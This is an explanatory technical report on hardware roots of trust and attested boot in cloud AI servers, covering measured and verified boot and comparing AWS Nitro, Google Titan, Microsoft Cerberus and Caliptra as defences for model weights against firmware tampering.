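# Hardware roots of trust and attested boot in cloud AI servers

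## Model weights, server firmware and the terms of attested boot

A hardware root of trust is a small chip, or an isolated block inside a larger chip, that must work correctly for a computer's later security checks to be reliable. Large cloud providers build such chips into their servers. The chip checks or records the low-level software that the main processors are about to run, and can sign a report of what the machine booted. Amazon's Nitro Security Chip, Google's Titan, Microsoft's Cerberus and the open Caliptra design each do some version of this.

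The same servers now hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it or following the restrictions its developer put on its use. An owner who puts weights in someone else's data centre therefore wants them to be readable only on machines that nobody has tampered with. How well the chips can ensure this depends on what is inside an AI server, who might attack it, and what "attested boot" covers.

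### The parts of an AI server

The DGX B200, which NVIDIA sells for training and running AI models, is a fairly typical AI server. Two Intel host processors with 56 cores each run the operating system. Eight GPUs do the AI arithmetic, each with 180 GB of memory, for a total of 1,440 GB. A GPU is one kind of accelerator, the general name for a chip that runs AI computations. Two switch chips connect the GPUs, and solid-state drives hold the operating system and cached data. According to NVIDIA's specification, the newer DGX B300 has 288 GB of memory per GPU, 2 TB of ordinary system memory, eight network cards for traffic with other servers and two more for storage and management.

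Each of these servers also has a baseboard management controller, or BMC, a small computer on the server board that is separate from the processors doing the server's main work. Administrators use it to manage the machine over the network, even when no operating system is running. On the B300 it gives them a remote keyboard, screen and mouse. On the B200 they can install new firmware through the BMC's network interface, as NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains.

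Firmware is low-level software stored on a component that runs before or beneath the operating system. Many components in an AI server have their own. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, from July 2026, lists separate versions for the BMC, the host processors' boot firmware, the GPUs and their switches, the power supplies, the drives, several kinds of connecting chip and more. Updating the motherboard's firmware, one component after another, takes about 85 minutes. The boot firmware is usually stored in a flash memory chip that the processor reads over a simple serial connection called SPI. Other components have their own flash or share that chip.

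Weights can stay encrypted on a drive, but they must be decrypted before an accelerator can compute with them. While a model runs, its decrypted weights sit in accelerator memory, usually split across several chips. The cloud company Vultr calls this sharding in its documentation, *Hardware Overview*. A model with 700 billion one-byte weights takes up 700 GB, which is far too much for one B200 GPU but comes to about 88 GB each across eight. Weights often pass through the host's system memory on the way to the accelerators. Some processors encrypt their memory, which helps protect against a thief who removes a memory module but not against code that has permission to read the memory.

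### Why firmware is worth attacking

Boot firmware sets up the memory and devices and then loads the operating system, so malicious boot firmware can alter the operating system as it loads. Some firmware also stays in memory and keeps running afterwards. In a draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Regenscheid (2017) warns that an attacker could use planted firmware to change low-level services or send data out of the machine.

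An administrator who suspects a break-in will normally wipe the drives and install a clean operating system, but this does not remove malicious code from the flash chips. In a cloud, that code can threaten later customers. Google (2024), in its account of its Titanium hardware security design, describes an attack in which a customer rents a whole physical machine, searches its peripherals for a vulnerable one, and plants code there to attack the next tenant.

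Peripherals matter because network cards and GPUs can carry firmware that the host processor executes during boot. A compromised network card can also read or alter the traffic that passes through it, as Regenscheid points out.

Security software on the host is a poor defence here because, as *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) puts it, "software cannot effectively verify itself". Malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can interfere with it, and firmware often has greater privileges than either. The root of trust is therefore a separate chip that the host's software cannot rewrite at will.

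Four kinds of attacker recur in this subject. Google's list of threats includes all four, though tampering by suppliers appears there under insiders with physical access.

- A remote intruder starts with no legitimate access to the provider's systems. Such a person often begins by taking over an employee's or contractor's account and then moves from machine to machine. Others rent a virtual machine and try to break out of it.
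- An insider with administrative access develops, debugs or operates the provider's software. One trick open to this person is to install an old, genuinely signed firmware version with a known hole, and then use the hole.
- Someone with physical access, such as a repair technician, can steal a drive, plug in a malicious device, attach a debugging tool, or chill a memory module so that it keeps its contents while it leaves the building.
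- A supplier, or somebody who intercepts a shipment, can plant firmware before the server ever reaches the data centre. Nobody at the cloud provider need do anything wrong.

The categories leak into one another. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials has the administrator's powers.

### Hashes, signatures and two ways to boot

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one byte gives an unrelated hash. No one has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature over some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that data.

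These two tools provide two ways to start a computer. In verified boot, code runs only if its signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage records a cryptographic hash of the next stage's code or configuration, called a measurement, before handing over control. Unlike verified boot, measured boot cannot stop a bad start on its own. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows a platform to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. The Trusted Computing Group is the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and measurements. Many servers use both verified and measured boot.

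Attested boot starts with a component that takes the first measurement, and no earlier component exists to check it. The Trusted Computing Group therefore defines a root of trust as a component that must behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. A buyer can learn who made the component and who evaluated its design, but otherwise has to trust it.

A TPM keeps measurements in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. The only way to add a measurement is an operation called "extend":

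new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two byte strings end to end. Suppose a machine boots in two stages, firmware and then an operating system, with measurements m1 and m2. The register starts at zero. It holds R1 = H(0 || m1) after the firmware and R2 = H(R1 || m2) after the operating system. If one byte of the firmware changes, its measurement is no longer m1, so R1 changes. R2 then changes too, because it is computed from R1, even though the operating system is the same.

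As a toy example, suppose every measurement is a two-digit number, and H joins its two inputs and takes the remainder after division by 97.

| | Firmware measurement | Register after firmware | Operating system measurement | Final register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | 41 | 0041 → 41 | 27 | 4127 → 53 |
| One byte altered | 86 | 0086 → 86 | 27 | 8627 → 91 |

Anyone who expects 53 and finds 91 knows that something changed. The result also depends on the order of the measurements, so taking the approved ones in reverse, 27 and then 41, gives 25 instead of 53.

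In the toy example, an attacker with the altered firmware could look for a second measurement that brings the register back to 53, and 86 works because 8686 leaves a remainder of 53. A real system needs a strong hash function such as SHA-256, which makes this search infeasible.

The timing of each measurement also matters, because firmware is measured before it runs. Altered firmware can record a false measurement for the operating system, but it cannot remove its own measurement, which is already in the register. Arthur and Challener make the same point about the one-way hash in *Platform Configuration Registers*. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* notes that the TPM offers only two operations on these registers, read and extend. Only a restart clears the boot measurements, and measurement then begins again.

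The final value shows that something differs but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of each measurement. Whoever checks the machine runs the log through the formula, confirms that the result matches the value in the register, and then examines the entries one at a time.

Attestation is a signed report of measurements that lets another party judge what a machine booted. The verifier is the party or service that compares the measurements with expected values. It normally supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign along with the registers, so that an attacker cannot replay an old report. The chip must also refuse to sign a forged report that software hands to it. A TPM therefore begins each report it generates with a fixed four-byte header, the last three bytes of which spell "TCG", and its attestation key will not sign outside data that begins with the same four bytes.

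In an attested boot, the machine's start-up measurements go through this comparison before it gets any work or secrets. Sealing achieves a similar result without an exchange of messages. A sealed secret is encrypted so that a machine can decrypt it only after booting approved software. Google (2024), describing how it enforces boot integrity on its production machines, calls the result "implicit attestation", meaning that a machine that can use its sealed credential must have booted what the policy required.

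### The duties in NIST SP 800-193

The usual benchmark for server firmware is a US guideline, NIST Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), finalised in May 2018. It calls for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them.

The 2017 draft explains how protection, detection and recovery work. For protection, a device keeps a public key, or the hash of one, where ordinary software cannot change it, and installs an update only if the signature is valid. The draft distinguishes an authentic update, which comes from the manufacturer, from an authorised one, which the machine's owner has agreed to install. Detection covers critical settings as well as code, since an attacker who can switch off a security check does not need to rewrite it. Recovery means restoring a good copy, for instance from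 a second flash chip. Regenscheid warns that if the restored copy has the flaw that let the attacker in, the machine may be attacked and repaired repeatedly.

The draft applies its guidelines to each device separately, because a single corrupted part can leave a whole server unable to start. The platform counts as "resilient" only when every critical device meets all the guidelines. Devices too simple to have their own root of trust may rely on another device's.

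The guideline mainly addresses destructive attacks, which leave a machine inoperable or permanently infected. A server could perform all three duties well without giving an outsider any evidence that it had, so an off-site owner of weights also needs attestation.

### Three claims to keep apart

People describing these systems often confuse three claims: that the machine booted approved code, that it is untampered, and that the weights are safe. Any one of these can be true while another is false.

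Attestation is direct evidence only that the machine booted approved code, and only if the root of trust works and the verifier's list is correct. Code is "approved" if somebody has put its hash or signer on that list, which doesn't necessarily make it trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group illustrates the difference with a bank and a thief, since we expect both to behave in character but only the bank deserves our trust. It also concedes that reputable suppliers sometimes ship code with security holes, so a verifier needs a way to revoke approval.

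The claim that a machine is untampered is much broader, since it covers wiring, added devices, and whatever has happened in memory since the machine started. Measurements cover the code and settings that went through the measuring chain, so a device soldered between the processor and the root of trust leaves no entry in the log. Google says its threat model includes attackers who tap the connection between the two to steal a machine's decrypted credential, and it acknowledges in its Titanium document that tampering with the SPI connection can defeat a root of trust outside the processor. Conversely, an untampered server that missed an update will fail attestation.

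The safety of the weights depends partly on things that no boot check examines. Someone may hold another copy, an administrator may have permission to export the file, or the software that serves the model may have a flaw that lets a remote intruder read memory even after a clean boot. If a tampered server fails attestation and the system holding the decryption key therefore withholds it, the server can leak only an encrypted file.

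## Checking firmware before the processor starts: Nitro, Titan and Cerberus

On an ordinary server, the processor runs whatever boot firmware is in the flash chip, even if an attacker has rewritten it. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes the usual boot order. The BMC sets up the hardware and lets the processor out of reset, a state in which a chip has power but executes nothing. The processor then reads the boot firmware from flash and runs it. The firmware loads a small program called a boot loader from the disk, which then loads the operating system.

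Amazon, Google and Microsoft each change the start of this sequence in roughly the same way. A security chip starts first and checks its own firmware while the main processor stays in reset. The security chip (or, in Amazon's case, a controller that commands it) then reads the processor's boot firmware and checks it against a public key or a list of approved versions. The processor comes out of reset and runs the firmware only if it passes.

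### Controlling the flash and the reset line

To check firmware before the processor starts, the security chip must control the wires to the flash and the processor's reset line. A TPM normally controls neither. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) contrasts Google's Titan with a TPM, which typically sits to one side of the boot path, so malicious firmware can ignore it until the machine needs a key from it. Titan is an interposer, a device on the wires between two chips. Every read of the boot firmware passes through it, and it can put the board back into reset at any time.

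An interposer can also block writes to the flash between its own check and the processor's read. Otherwise, an attacker could change the firmware after it passed the check, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Because the interposer controls the reset line, it can also control which components start first, which McCune and Altherr value as a defence against malicious peripherals.

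Blocking a write is difficult because the SPI connection was not designed for a third device. A Microsoft patent by Kelly, Weimer and colleagues (2020), *Serial peripheral interface filter for processor security*, describes one solution. An SPI wire called "chip select" carries a low signal while the processor is sending the flash a command. The filter reads the command as it is sent and, if it detects a write to a read-only region, drives chip select high before the last bit of the address arrives. The flash receives a truncated command and discards it, as it would after an electrical fault. On a common type of flash chip, an erase command consists of an 8-bit instruction code followed by a 24-bit address, so the filter has to act before bit 32.

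The *SPI Device HWIP Technical Specification* from OpenTitan, an open-source project to design root-of-trust chips, describes a similar filter, which raises chip select and also stops the clock signal to the flash. The same hardware can change addresses in transit, so the chip can serve either of two stored firmware images while the processor reads from the same location.

The security chip needs a trustworthy start of its own, and here the usual answer is read-only memory (ROM) whose contents nobody can alter after manufacture. Kelly, in *Hardware Secure Boot*, sets out the steps in a specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware:

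1. Before the device goes into use, someone burns the hash of a public key into its fuses, which are permanent.
2. At power-on, the ROM code copies the full public key and the first piece of changeable firmware into the chip's internal memory.
3. The ROM code hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses.
4. If they match, the ROM code uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and only then runs the firmware.

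Copying all the firmware into the chip before checking it prevents changes between the check and execution, because the chip runs the same copy that it checked. The specification also recommends using the fused key to sign a list of other keys, which then sign the firmware. This lets the owner keep the most important private key offline and use it rarely.

### Amazon: the Nitro Controller and the Nitro Security Chip

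AWS, Amazon's cloud division, splits each server into two parts. The main board carries the processors that run customers' work. One or more Nitro Cards, which are separate computers with their own chips and firmware, handle networking, storage and management. The primary card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the AWS systems that manage it.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* gives a boot sequence that begins on the Controller and reaches the main board late:

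1. The Controller's chip starts from its boot ROM, which measures and verifies the early firmware in the Controller's own flash.
2. As start-up continues, a TPM helps to detect changes. If there are none, keys locked in the TPM unlock further keys, and these decrypt the data that the Controller needs to carry on.
3. If something has changed, that data stays encrypted. AWS removes the server from service immediately, and it hosts no customer work.
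4. Once running, the Controller verifies the BIOS (the main processors' boot firmware), the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware.
5. The Controller then instructs the Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the main board and controls the physical reset pins, to release the processors and the BMC.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of sealing. Altered Controller firmware cannot decrypt what it needs, so the protection does not rely on that firmware to halt itself. An encrypted solid-state drive attached to the Controller stores the firmware for the whole server. The TPM and the Controller's verified boot together protect the drive's key.

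The BMC releases the processor in the ordinary boot order, but on a Nitro server it too has to wait for the Controller.

Many customers rent virtual machines, so their servers also need a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. The Controller gives the main board a read-only boot drive containing a known-good copy. The board thus receives the hypervisor much as it receives firmware, and there is no ordinary disk for an attacker to alter.

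Accounts of Nitro differ on which component is the root of trust. AWS's design paper places the root of trust in the Controller and its verified boot, and describes the Security Chip as the link that extends this trust to the main board. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of conference slides by an Amazon vice president, labels the Security Chip itself "Hardware root of trust". The design paper is the better guide because it explains which part controls which. The Security Chip releases the processors when the Controller signals it to, so a flaw in the Controller's firmware could defeat the check on the main board even if the Security Chip worked perfectly.

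Mistakes in the boot ROM are especially serious because AWS cannot patch it after manufacture. AWS notes that each stage of boot code must be functionally correct as well as unmodified. It has therefore applied formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a program can behave.

AWS has proved that the code that reads control messages arriving at the Controller from the network is free of memory-safety errors for any configuration file and any network input. Such errors let malformed input read or overwrite memory that the program should not touch, and intruders often exploit them. The proof is a much stronger result than testing can give, but it does not establish whether AWS has approved the right firmware in the first place. Wilson also reports 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for a newer product, the Nitro Isolation Engine, but these concern the separation of virtual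 machines from one another, not the boot sequence.

### Google: Titan's seven steps

Google designed its earliest Titan chips in 2014. A Titan chip contains a small secure processor, circuits for encryption and hashing, a random number generator, and its own memory. It can guard a server's main processor, a BMC, or an accelerator for machine learning. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) gives seven steps from power-on:

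1. Titan holds the main processor in reset while its own internal processor starts from ROM.
2. Titan runs a self-test to check that nobody has tampered with its memory, including the ROM.
3. The ROM code verifies the signature on Titan's firmware. It also mixes the identity of that firmware into the chip's keys, so different firmware gets different keys.
4. The ROM code loads the verified firmware.
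5. Titan's firmware verifies the signature on the contents of the main processor's boot flash. Until this succeeds, the main processor cannot read the flash.
6. Titan releases the main processor from reset.
7. The main processor's firmware continues the start-up and may launch further images. It can measure these and send the measurements to Titan.

Google calls the result "first-instruction integrity", meaning that it can identify the software a machine booted from the first instruction onwards. A processor has some code built in, so it is not obvious which instruction counts as the first. McCune and Altherr take it to be the first data loaded from storage that somebody could have changed. This can be something loaded before the boot firmware, such as a microcode patch, which modifies how the processor carries out instructions. Google says it knows which microcode patches a processor fetched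 before the boot firmware began.

Titan checks settings as well as code. The flash also holds the ordered list of devices the machine may boot from, and an attacker who changes that list could start a different operating system without modifying the firmware. Titan can check a region of the flash without interpreting its data, as long as the expected contents are known.

Titan's direct control ends at step 6. Savagaonkar and Porter explain that the boot firmware then verifies the boot loader, which verifies the operating system. Titan can record what the firmware reports in step 7, but it has already approved that firmware and must rely on it to report correctly. If the firmware has an exploitable flaw, everything after it is in doubt.

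Titan sometimes checks the main processor's firmware less directly. In Zaius, a server design that Google published with complete schematics, Titan checks the BMC's firmware, and the BMC can then check the main processor's. This saves a chip, but the check on the main processor's firmware also depends on the BMC's code.

Processor makers sell their own checks, such as Intel Boot Guard, which verifies boot firmware from inside the processor's hardware. McCune and Altherr object that such features work on only one vendor's products and leave out the BMC and the network card. They found that Titan could run alongside Boot Guard, and they prefer to have both because a lone insider at Google or Intel could not then defeat both checks.

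McCune and Altherr acknowledge that putting a chip on the SPI wires also has drawbacks. Titan needs time to examine each command, so Google runs the connection more slowly than normal. To use made-up but plausible numbers, reading a 32-megabyte firmware image (256 million bits) over one wire takes about five seconds at 50 million bits per second, and about ten at half that speed. Peripherals are harder still, because they must be ready when the server looks for its attached devices during start-up. Google met those deadlines, but with tight margins and extra engineering. It was unsure enough about the idea that its early boards included a fallback in which Titan was missing or was not on the SPI connection.

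### Microsoft: Cerberus and its firmware manifest

Microsoft announced Project Cerberus in 2017 and contributed a draft specification to the Open Compute Project. Cerberus is a microcontroller that intercepts the host's accesses to flash over SPI. Microsoft intended it to work with any manufacturer's processor and to protect firmware before boot, during boot and while the server runs.

The distinctive part of Cerberus is its Platform Firmware Manifest, a signed list of the firmware versions authorised for a machine. An operator can remove a version with a known vulnerability from the list even though that version's signature is still valid. According to Microsoft's Azure documentation, Cerberus checks firmware against this manifest and sends a measurement to Azure's Host Attestation Service, which admits or rejects the server.

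An attacker might respond by restoring an old manifest that still allows the bad version. To prevent this, Weimer and Hamdy (2021), in *Project Cerberus*, their attestation specification for the Open Compute Project, give every manifest a version number that can only increase. They also expect manifests to be stored in flash outside the chip, which may lack the memory to hold a whole one. In one scheme, the chip verifies the manifest once and keeps a hash of its table of contents. Whenever it needs an entry, it rereads the table and checks it against the saved hash to detect a manifest altered after the first check.

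The results go into as many as five measurement registers, which work like those in a TPM. Weimer and Hamdy recommend the following layout for a chip that guards another processor's flash:

- Register 0 covers the Cerberus chip's own firmware.
- Registers 1 and 2 cover the manifests in use and the results of checking the processor's firmware against them.
- Registers 3 and 4 are available for the processor's own measurements.

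If an operator installs a new manifest, register 1 or 2 changes but register 0 does not, so a verifier can tell a policy change from a change in the security chip itself.

Cerberus also has to deal with firmware that fails. According to the *Project Cerberus* chapter of an online guide to boot security, the flash is divided into three areas. The active area contains the firmware that normally runs, the recovery area a spare copy, and the staging area a new version awaiting installation. Code in the Cerberus chip verifies each of them at the relevant moment. The guide also notes that Intel Boot Guard has an advantage because it can mitigate attacks on the wires, which are a weak point for any separate chip.

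Azure's current root of trust is less clear. Microsoft's documentation still presents Cerberus as the anchor for Azure's firmware, but a newer Microsoft account describes a Datacenter Secure Control Module. This module contains a BMC design called Hydra, whose built-in root of trust restricts access to the BMC's firmware, authenticates it and measures it. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, calls the module Azure's secure management controller and platform root of trust. A separate controller, Azure Boost, runs management services away from the customer's processors, much as the Nitro Controller does, and allows only systems with an approved configuration to access Azure.

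Kelly says that all new Azure servers in 2025 received the Azure Integrated HSM, a hardware security module that keeps encryption keys away from the software using them. Its firmware builds on Cerberus code, according to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, so the code is in wide use. But the module's main job is to protect keys, and its presence does not show that every Azure server now has a separate Cerberus chip guarding the host's flash.

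### How the designs handle writes, repairs and accelerators

| | Nitro | Titan | Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware writes while the server runs | The Security Chip intercepts them, under the Controller's control | Titan allows only authentic images into the flash | The chip intercepts flash accesses and enforces access rules |
| Updates | The Controller validates them | Titan checks the signature when the update arrives and again at boot | The chip verifies the new version in a staging area |
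| Corrupted firmware | The main processors stay in reset; AWS withdraws a server whose Controller fails its own checks | Titan can rewrite the flash without the host's help | The chip verifies a spare copy in a recovery area |
| Accelerators | AWS does not list their firmware separately | Google names them as devices Titan can guard | Outside the first draft; Microsoft now claims all peripherals |

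Nitro, Titan and Cerberus all check firmware at boot and control writes to it. With only the boot check, an intruder could plant firmware and the operator wouldn't find out until the next restart, perhaps months later. Write control alone would miss firmware that somebody planted in the factory, before the chip began controlling writes.

Updates also give attackers an opportunity, because something must be allowed to write to the flash. Titan can handle updates without trusting the host. It can keep two images on the flash, and write and verify the new one while the server runs on the old one. At the next restart it switches to the new image, holding the board in reset for as long as necessary. This takes roughly twice the flash space. Google presents the method mainly as a way to shorten downtime, but the second image is also useful if the first one breaks.

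OpenPRoT, an open specification for root-of-trust firmware, lists two side-by-side flash chips, with one image on each, as the preferred layout. The alternative, for boards with little room, is a single chip with twice the capacity. One version of the design in the Microsoft patent also uses two flash chips. Its filter receives one chip-select signal from the processor and controls a separate chip-select signal for each flash chip.

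A recovery path that skips the signature check would be an obvious target for attackers. Kelly's Open Compute Project specification requires that every recovery path verify signatures and that a failed check never leave a device beyond repair. It also requires devices to reject older firmware, even if it is validly signed. The recovery copy therefore needs updating too, or the device may reject it.

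When a Controller check fails, AWS withdraws the server from service. The server then earns nothing, but AWS doesn't have to rely on an automatic repair of hardware that may be under attack. That tradeoff is perhaps reasonable for a company with a very large number of servers.

The accelerator row is the most important for model weights, but also the least satisfactory. Google says Titan might be paired with a machine learning accelerator, but this describes what the chip can do and doesn't identify which products have it. Microsoft's 2017 draft covered only the motherboard and named GPUs, drives and network cards as a later aim. Azure's documentation now says that Cerberus measurements can validate "all peripherals". It gives network cards and systems-on-a-chip as examples but doesn't mention GPUs.

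AWS says the Nitro Controller manages the firmware of the server's other components and checks "all other system firmware" before the processors start. This could include GPU firmware, but when AWS describes control over updates, it refers to devices on the main board and the Nitro Cards. It mentions GPUs mainly as hardware that the hypervisor assigns to virtual machines.

### A rented bare-metal server

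Google describes an attack in which one tenant of a bare-metal server, a whole physical machine rented without a hypervisor, plants code for the next tenant. Firmware is hard to protect on such a server. A hypervisor normally stops a virtual machine from sending commands to the flash, but a bare-metal customer controls the processor and can send any command the processor can.

In February 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that this was a practical problem, which it named Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the server. When they rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the factory BMC firmware on every bare-metal server before giving it to the next customer.

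Rewriting the firmware between customers is sensible, but it gives no protection while the first customer still has the machine. It can also fail if the BMC installs its own updates, because malicious firmware could report success and leave itself in place.

According to AWS, Nitro's Security Chip prevents the main processors from updating any firmware in bare-metal mode. The chip also sits on the high-speed connection between the processors and the BMC, so AWS can block traffic there, closing a route to the component that Eclypsium altered. If a change did get through, the Controller's check of the BMC firmware should catch it at the next reset. This is AWS's account of its own design, but the mechanism is specific enough to be credible.

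Titan would stop the same attack at a slightly different point. Where it guards the BMC's flash, it would reject the altered image because it lacks a valid signature, and would check the flash again at the next boot. Microsoft's SPI filter patent, filed in April 2018, also lists bare metal among the ways a modern data centre exposes firmware to attack. Such a filter would cut off the write if it targeted a protected region. None of these checks alone would stop a tenant from installing an old version with a valid signature and a known vulnerability. To prevent that, the chip must also enforce a minimum version or a current manifest.

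Checking firmware is harder on an AI server because a GPU or network card often has its own flash, wired to the card rather than the main board. A bare-metal customer can send the card an update over PCIe, the connection between the server's processors and its cards. That update never crosses the SPI wires that Titan or Cerberus monitors on the main board, so the card has to reject bad firmware itself.

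The Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes a model in which every peripheral has its own root of trust. This root of trust checks the device's firmware at boot, protects its updates and recovers it after corruption. The main board's chip then requests evidence from each device of what it is running. A server with eight GPUs therefore has eight more roots of trust, each next to the memory that holds the decrypted weights.

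## Caliptra: a root of trust inside the processor or accelerator

If every GPU, drive and network card has its own root of trust, a cloud provider has to assess each maker's design separately. *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, the Open Compute Project's launch statement for Caliptra, says that these designs offered inconsistent protection and that server makers supplemented them with a separate chip on the motherboard.

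Caliptra is a shared design for a small block of circuitry, with its own firmware, that any chip maker can build into a processor, accelerator or drive controller. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, one commercial reason for the project was that Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in the chips they bought, and AMD, which supplied both, wanted them to agree on one.

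### What a block inside the chip adds

The weak point of a root of trust on the board is the wiring between the flash and the processor. An interposer there could send good firmware to the root-of-trust chip and different firmware to the processor. A root of trust inside the processor measures the bytes that arrive there, so a rogue device on the board can't pass off the wrong firmware as good. Google gives this as a reason for using Caliptra.

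The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, maintains the Caliptra code. Its specification, *Caliptra*, gives the highest priority to devices that handle users' data unencrypted. An accelerator holding decrypted weights qualifies. Version 2.0 extended the scope to hard drives, memory modules, power supplies and BMCs.

The block's narrow job is to identify the chip, record what the chip booted and sign reports about it. It does not have to encrypt data at the speed of a memory or network connection, so model weights don't pass through it on their way to the accelerator's arithmetic units. Microsoft's Bryan Kelly, quoted by SemiAnalysis, wanted to keep the block small because managers tend to add features to a secure component until it is no longer very secure.

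### Passive mode: the host chip deposits measurements

The first versions of Caliptra worked only in what the specification now calls passive mode. The host chip, meaning the chip that contains Caliptra, runs its own start-up and Caliptra keeps the record:

1. Power-on logic starts the host chip's ROM and Caliptra's ROM.
2. The host's ROM waits for a signal that Caliptra is ready, then fetches the first piece of changeable firmware.
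3. If this is Caliptra's own firmware, the host places it in a 128-kilobyte buffer called the mailbox. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
4. If it is the host's firmware, the host's ROM measures it and deposits the measurement in Caliptra before running it.
5. Each stage of the host's firmware then fetches, checks and measures the next, and deposits the measurement before handing over control.
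6. Once Caliptra's firmware is running, it can sign reports of the deposited measurements.

The chip maker can choose the order of steps 3 and 4, within limits. Until Caliptra's firmware runs, only its ROM can accept measurements, and the ROM can store at most eight. The host must deposit one for every piece of security-sensitive code or configuration it loads during this period.

Suppose an accelerator loads nine such pieces before it starts Caliptra's firmware, but only the first eight fit. The specification then requires the chip to disable attestation until its next cold reset, a restart from the powered-off state. Otherwise Caliptra could sign a report that looked complete but omitted the ninth piece. The accelerator might still compute normally, but a verifier would receive no evidence from it and should treat it like a machine that failed. The designer's simplest remedy is to load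 Caliptra's firmware earlier.

A more basic weakness of passive mode is that Caliptra records whatever measurements the host gives it. The host's ROM makes the first measurement, and a bug in that ROM could let an attacker submit a false value. The specification's threat table lists a host chip that sends manipulated measurements, but the mitigation entry is blank. In this mode, Caliptra also can't stop the host from running bad firmware, so the host needs its own verified boot.

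Passive Caliptra also does not handle updates or recovery, two of the duties in NIST's guideline, so another component, such as a root of trust on the board, has to. CHIPS Alliance argues that leaving them out does not weaken protection against a physical attacker, who can easily defeat update and recovery wherever they are implemented. That is reasonable for physical attacks, but most attackers are remote, and the server still needs the board's chip to work against them.

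### Subsystem mode: Caliptra authorises the firmware

Caliptra 2.0 added a second mode in which the block decides what may run. It comes with another small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), for the chip maker's own start-up code. The boot then goes as follows:

1. The ROMs of Caliptra and the MCU start. The limit of eight early measurements applies here too, with the same penalty.
2. A component on the board, typically the BMC, sends Caliptra's firmware over a serial connection in pieces of up to 256 bytes. Caliptra's ROM checks, measures and starts it.
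3. The BMC sends a signed manifest with the expected hashes of the host chip's firmware. Caliptra verifies and measures the manifest.
4. The BMC sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra copies it into a region of memory that the MCU cannot yet access, hashes it there and compares the result with the manifest.
5. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU runs the firmware.
6. The MCU fetches firmware for the rest of the chip, and Caliptra authorises each piece against the manifest.

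The private memory in step 4 stops anyone from swapping the firmware between the check and its use. The arrangement also greatly reduces the need to trust the BMC. A compromised BMC can withhold firmware, which stops the chip from starting, but any bytes it alters will fail a signature or hash check.

Step 6 depends more on the chip maker. The go bit for each piece of firmware can drive a physical wire, which a designer can use to prevent a processor core from executing anything Caliptra hasn't approved. But the chip maker is responsible for the circuits outside the Caliptra subsystem, and the specification only gives recommendations for them. If the wire isn't connected, Caliptra's decision takes effect only if the host's firmware follows it.

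Large accelerators often combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. In the specification's plan for these, a primary chiplet boots as described above, and its MCU passes firmware to the others using the same protocol the BMC used.

The published text for version 2.1 still contains editors' notes on unfinished parts. One concerns an optional step in which the chip accepts outside data before deriving its keys. According to the note, the security impact of that step "is being analyzed".

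### Vendor and owner signatures

Caliptra's own firmware needs two signatures, one from the vendor, which made the chip, and one from the owner, which operates it. In a cloud, the owner is normally the cloud provider. The vendor's signature makes an update authentic in NIST's sense, and the owner's makes it authorised.

The firmware image includes the public keys. Caliptra's ROM checks the vendor's keys against a hash in the chip's fuses and confirms that nobody has revoked the key in use. It then checks both signatures over the image's header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hashes of the firmware, so the signatures also cover the table and the firmware.

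The chip must have the vendor's value in its fuses before it leaves the unprovisioned state, but the owner's is optional. If the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts whichever owner key comes with the image and keeps that key until it loses power. An attacker could therefore add their own signature to genuine vendor firmware and boot it. Caliptra puts a hash of the owner key in its measurements and a certificate, so a verifier can detect the substitution, but only if it compares that hash with the expected one.

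In Caliptra, "owner" means the owner of the hardware, not of the model weights, so these controls do not let an AI developer veto firmware. If a cloud provider signs a version that the developer considers unsafe, the chip will run it, and the developer can only reject the chip's attestation and withhold the weights.

Caliptra also checks the firmware's security version number, which rises with security fixes, against a minimum stored in fuses. It rejects firmware below the minimum even if both signatures are valid. Burned fuses cannot be reset, so the supply is limited. The specification calls for a counter that can reach at least 64, which owners are expected to use sparingly. A chip maker can turn the check off if the board's root of trust handles old versions instead, and Caliptra records that choice.

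### Debug settings and updates without a restart

Most chips have a debug port that lets engineers inspect faults. On a production accelerator the port is dangerous, because it can give an operator access to unencrypted registers for any customer's work. The firmware's measurement is the same whether the port is open or closed, so a verifier that checked only firmware could approve a chip from which somebody was reading the model weights.

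Caliptra measures the debug setting separately, along with the chip's stage of life (blank, in manufacturing or in production). At boot, the ROM issues a certificate with a flag to mark a chip that is open to debugging. Opening debug access erases Caliptra's secrets and replaces the chip's unique secret with a publicly known value, so the chip can no longer sign with its production identity. Only a cold boot can return the chip to the locked state.

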